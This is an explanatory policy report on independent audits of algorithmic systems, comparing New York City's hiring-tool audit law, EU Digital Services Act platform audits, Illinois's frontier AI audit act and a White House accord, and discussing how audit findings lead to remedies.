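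WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since increased the department's budget and staff, and that it has a new division for research and data analysis. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and can subpoena companies. In October 2026 Levine set out an AI strategy that stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. But many of the department's recent initiatives concern prices and subscriptions, and extra staff won't make the audit law much more effective if they still wait for applicants to complain.

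### Why New York's audits reveal so little

The narrow definition is one cause, because an employer's duties depend on how much weight it says it gives the score. Wright and colleagues suggest applying the law to any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer uses it. That would cover some tools with little influence, but it would remove the incentive to describe an influential score as a minor factor.

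Employers also decide first whether the law applies to them, and the DCWP keeps no list of those who have decided that it doesn't. Of 26 firms that replied to Wright and colleagues, 23 said they were exempt. Many may be right. One firm said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, which is a lawful way to avoid an audit. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black reported finding published results from only five companies about two months after enforcement began, and described ways employers avoided the law. A short public statement of why a tool is exempt, like the entries in the EU's register of high-risk exemptions, would at least give investigators something to check.

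Missing data makes the published reports less reliable, though it can't explain why so few employers publish them. Suppose the records show that a tool selected 500 of 1,000 men (50 per cent) and 225 of 500 women (45 per cent), which gives an impact ratio of 0.90. Another 250 applicants didn't state their sex. If they were 150 men, 75 of whom were selected, and 100 women, 10 of whom were selected, the true ratio is 0.78. The auditor has to report that 250 applicants were left out of the calculation, but not how much they could change the result.

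Auditors also have a lot of freedom in how they use the data they have. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that an employer can exclude certain periods if it discloses this, and that the city lets the auditor decide how to interpret the evidence. The audit firm Eticas collected published audits while building software to automate auditing. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists data reliability and the range of groups covered among the problems the firm met. Employers usually rent their tools, so the auditor may have no access to the vendor's model or training data.

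Weak enforcement makes all of this worse, because an employer that wrongly claims an exemption or hides a bad result has little to fear. Nobody yet knows how much each cause contributes. The DCWP could find out by requiring 200 randomly chosen large employers to show which hiring software they use, how much weight they give its output and any audits they have paid for. The city would need a wider definition if most were exempt, or inspections and larger fines if most were covered and had hidden their audits.

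### Yearly audits of online platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates how online services deal with illegal content, advertising and risks to users. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission publishes a list of the services covered, so a platform can't quietly decide that it is exempt. The auditor can demand data and visit the premises, and can't have sold related services to the platform in the previous year.

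Auditors grade a platform's compliance with each duty separately. According to the EU's audit rules, as copied by Eurlexa, "positive" means the auditor has reasonable assurance that the platform complied. "Positive with comments" means the auditor has the same assurance but has remarks on the benchmarks or recommends improvements too small to change the conclusion. A platform that didn't comply gets a "negative", and an auditor who can't reach a conclusion issues a disclaimer.

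Most platforms hired large accounting firms for the first audits, and 19 providers published the results at the end of 2024. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counted adverse or qualified overall opinions for 18 of the 19. The exception was Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, which was also the only one without a negative grade on any duty, according to KPMG. Judged duty by duty, the picture is much milder. KPMG (2026), which sells assurance services itself, compared the first two years:

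| Grade | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

These counts are compatible because a platform has dozens of duties, and failing a few is enough to prevent a positive overall opinion. If a platform had 50 duties and an independent 11 per cent chance of failing each, its chance of passing them all would be about 0.3 per cent.

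Nearly every auditor reported some failure in the first audits, even though platforms chose and paid their auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old system. Auditors were much less critical on the broadest duties, which require a platform to assess and reduce "systemic" risks such as harm to fundamental rights. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) found that most grades on these duties were positive or positive with comments, and that only the social network X received any negatives. Auditors had mainly checked whether platforms had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a countermeasure, so a platform could pass with a well-documented countermeasure that didn't work.

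Auditors also issued four disclaimers, all for providers that the Commission was investigating for possible breaches of these same duties. An auditor may have good reasons not to prejudge an investigation, but the disclaimers left the public without an independent conclusion about some of the platforms under the most suspicion.

Another weakness is that each platform chooses the benchmarks it thinks show compliance and gives them to its auditor, because the law's duties are broad. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counts the publication of these benchmarks among the few useful disclosures in the first reports, since outsiders can now argue about them. The fall in negative grades in the second year could therefore reflect better compliance, better paperwork or easier benchmarks.

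In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*, Scott (2024) found the documents long and often unwieldy. Solarova and Pecher (2026) examined audit reports on three duties concerning algorithms: the ban on advertising based on profiles of children, the limits on using sensitive data for advertising, and transparency about how platforms recommend content. They observe that little is known about how well these audits verify compliance. For the first duty, an auditor could run test accounts for fictional 15-year-olds with different interests and check whether the advertisements match those interests. This test could reveal a fault in the platform's software that a review of its written policy could not.

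If the grade isn't positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable, according to the copy of the law in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. The platform has a month to adopt a report that explains how it will carry out the recommendations, or why it won't and what it will do instead. It must also publish the audit and its response. The response can be brief. X was graded positive with comments on a duty to tell users about out-of-court dispute bodies, and it wrote "Not applicable" because the auditor had recommended no measures.

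An auditor can't force a platform to change, but the Commission can, and it may fine the platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover. In its detailed rules for the audits, the European Union describes their findings as information for supervisors. The Commission also acts without audit findings. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million after an investigation it had opened a year before the first audits came out.

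### Illinois and the largest AI developers

In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the first US state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Its criteria for who must be audited differ from those in New York City's law. According to Cooley (2026), the requirement applies only to developers that have yearly revenue above $500 million and develop frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Coverage does not depend on how a system affects any one person's rights. The law would therefore exclude the vendor of a sepsis alarm, as well as a benefits agency that trains its own small fraud model, even if the model delayed payments to many honest claimants.

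The Illinois AI safety act targets catastrophes, such as an AI system that helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction or carry out a major cyberattack. Large developers must publish a framework for managing those risks and follow it. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as a large developer if that is later, each must hire "a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" every year (act quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). The audit covers the act's requirements for the framework, according to Wilson Sonsini. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) lists some of them, including how the developer protects unreleased models from theft and makes sure that staff follow the framework.

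Because developers write their own frameworks, they have considerable control over what the auditor checks. They can also change a framework if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days. A developer could loosen a safety test, explain why and still pass the next audit, as long as the revised framework meets the act's minimum requirements. An auditor would still catch a developer that promised a test and never ran it, which outsiders mostly can't check at present.

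The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and the results also go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) notes that the act also sets requirements for access and for keeping audit records. How far auditors can look inside the models will largely determine which of the four AI Assurance Levels these audits resemble.

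Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These equal 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the act's $500 million revenue threshold, and are trivial for the biggest developers. A damaging audit report could cost a developer more than the fines by alarming customers and investors.

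Advocates pushed for similar audits in California's and New York's frontier AI laws, but legislators dropped them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Most of the Illinois act takes effect in January 2027, and the extra year before the audit requirement begins gives auditors time to build expertise. Federal rules may replace parts of the act before then. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state must list any federal law, regulation or guidance that is at least as strict on matters such as audits, and that developers may then be able to comply with that instead.

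### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). But the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

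The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). By 31 December 2026, each company must have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that there is no penalty for missing the date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

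The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before they know what standards the controls have to meet. An auditor can use January to learn how a company works, but can't agree on a sensible scope or price for checking controls against unfinished standards. This sequence also lets companies choose an auditor and then argue for standards that suit the work the auditor already does.

Another objection is that the auditors have no standard to meet. Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the AI auditors, and the article's headline calls the gap a "giant loophole". Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain if the accord required accreditation, but the objection is sound. A company could meet the deadline by hiring a consultancy that has never tested a frontier model, and the public could not easily tell that consultancy from a capable one.

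Accreditation alone wouldn't solve this, because the best-known standard for AI certifiers covers only audits of management systems. The task force could start with a simpler step and require each company to name its auditor and disclose the auditor's relevant experience, what access it had and any other business it does with the company. Companies could also be required to let a second team repeat part of the audit, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

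### From a finding to a remedy

An audit helps the people a system has harmed only if somebody acts on the result. The three laws differ most in what happens next:

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for audit by | The employer's reliance on the tool | Number of users | Revenue and computing power used in training |
| Auditor's criteria | Fixed calculations, no pass mark | Legal duties, with the platform's benchmarks | Legal requirements for the developer's own framework |
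| Publication | Summary on the employer's website | Audit report and the platform's response | Summary and redacted report |
| Largest penalty | $1,500 per violation, with each day counted separately | 6% of worldwide turnover | $3 million per violation |

Publishing audits works if readers can act on the results. Local Law 144 relies on job applicants to avoid unfair employers, but the students in Wright and colleagues' study often couldn't find a report in half an hour. None of the reports explained the results well enough to guide a decision. Even an applicant who understood an impact ratio of 0.85 wouldn't know whether the employer's human recruiters were fairer. Lawyers, journalists and regulators are better placed to use the figures, and a single public register would save them from searching thousands of websites. Employers would still have a reason to hide bad results, but the city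 could reduce that problem by having auditors send every completed audit directly to the DCWP.

A duty to correct faults would be stronger. Under Local Law 144 an employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, unless someone showed that it broke another law. Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum ratio, even an arbitrary one. But a fixed minimum would punish some employers for chance results in small groups and give auditors' clients another reason to want favourable figures. It might be better to borrow from the Digital Services Act and require any employer with a ratio below 0.8 to investigate, publish its plan and have the tool tested again within, say, six months.

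Sometimes a system should be out of use while its owner fixes it. New York's law forbids using a tool that has not had a recent audit, but it does not forbid using one that did badly in its audit. US federal agencies must stop using high-impact AI that lacks the required safeguards, although the agency itself usually judges whether it complies. An outside regulator with the power to order a halt would be less likely than the agency to put convenience first. It would also need the power to order less drastic measures, because the process the system replaced may be worse. If nurses respond to a sepsis alarm quickly by day but too slowly at night, turning it off completely could cause deaths during the day.

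Courts can use audit results even when the audit law provides no remedy. Local Law 144 leaves applicants' existing rights to sue intact, whereas the Illinois act gives individuals no right to sue under it. In the Netherlands, tables of a fraud model's past decisions served as evidence of indirect discrimination. But a lawyer can only use what the auditor measured. In 2023, iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the US government's first case about algorithmic hiring bias, over software that automatically rejected older applicants. The calculations required by Local Law 144 would not have revealed this bias, because they don't include age.

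A finding about a group also doesn't identify the individuals who deserve a remedy. Suppose an audit of the fraud model confirms the gap described earlier, in which the agency wrongly held 400 claims from a minority with 24,000 honest claimants and 400 from the other 72,000 honest claimants. At the other claimants' rate, the minority would have had about 133 wrongful holds, so the gap accounts for roughly 267 of the 400, but nobody can tell which ones. If each claimant had to prove that the model's bias caused the delay, almost all of them would lose.

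The agency could instead treat all 800 honest claimants alike, since it delayed each of their claims without good reason. It would apologise to them in writing and repay any late fees their landlords had charged. For claims still on hold, it would offer a quick appeal to someone who can release the money without seeing the score. The agency has the claimants' names and addresses on file, but a law that requires only an audit does not oblige it to look them up.
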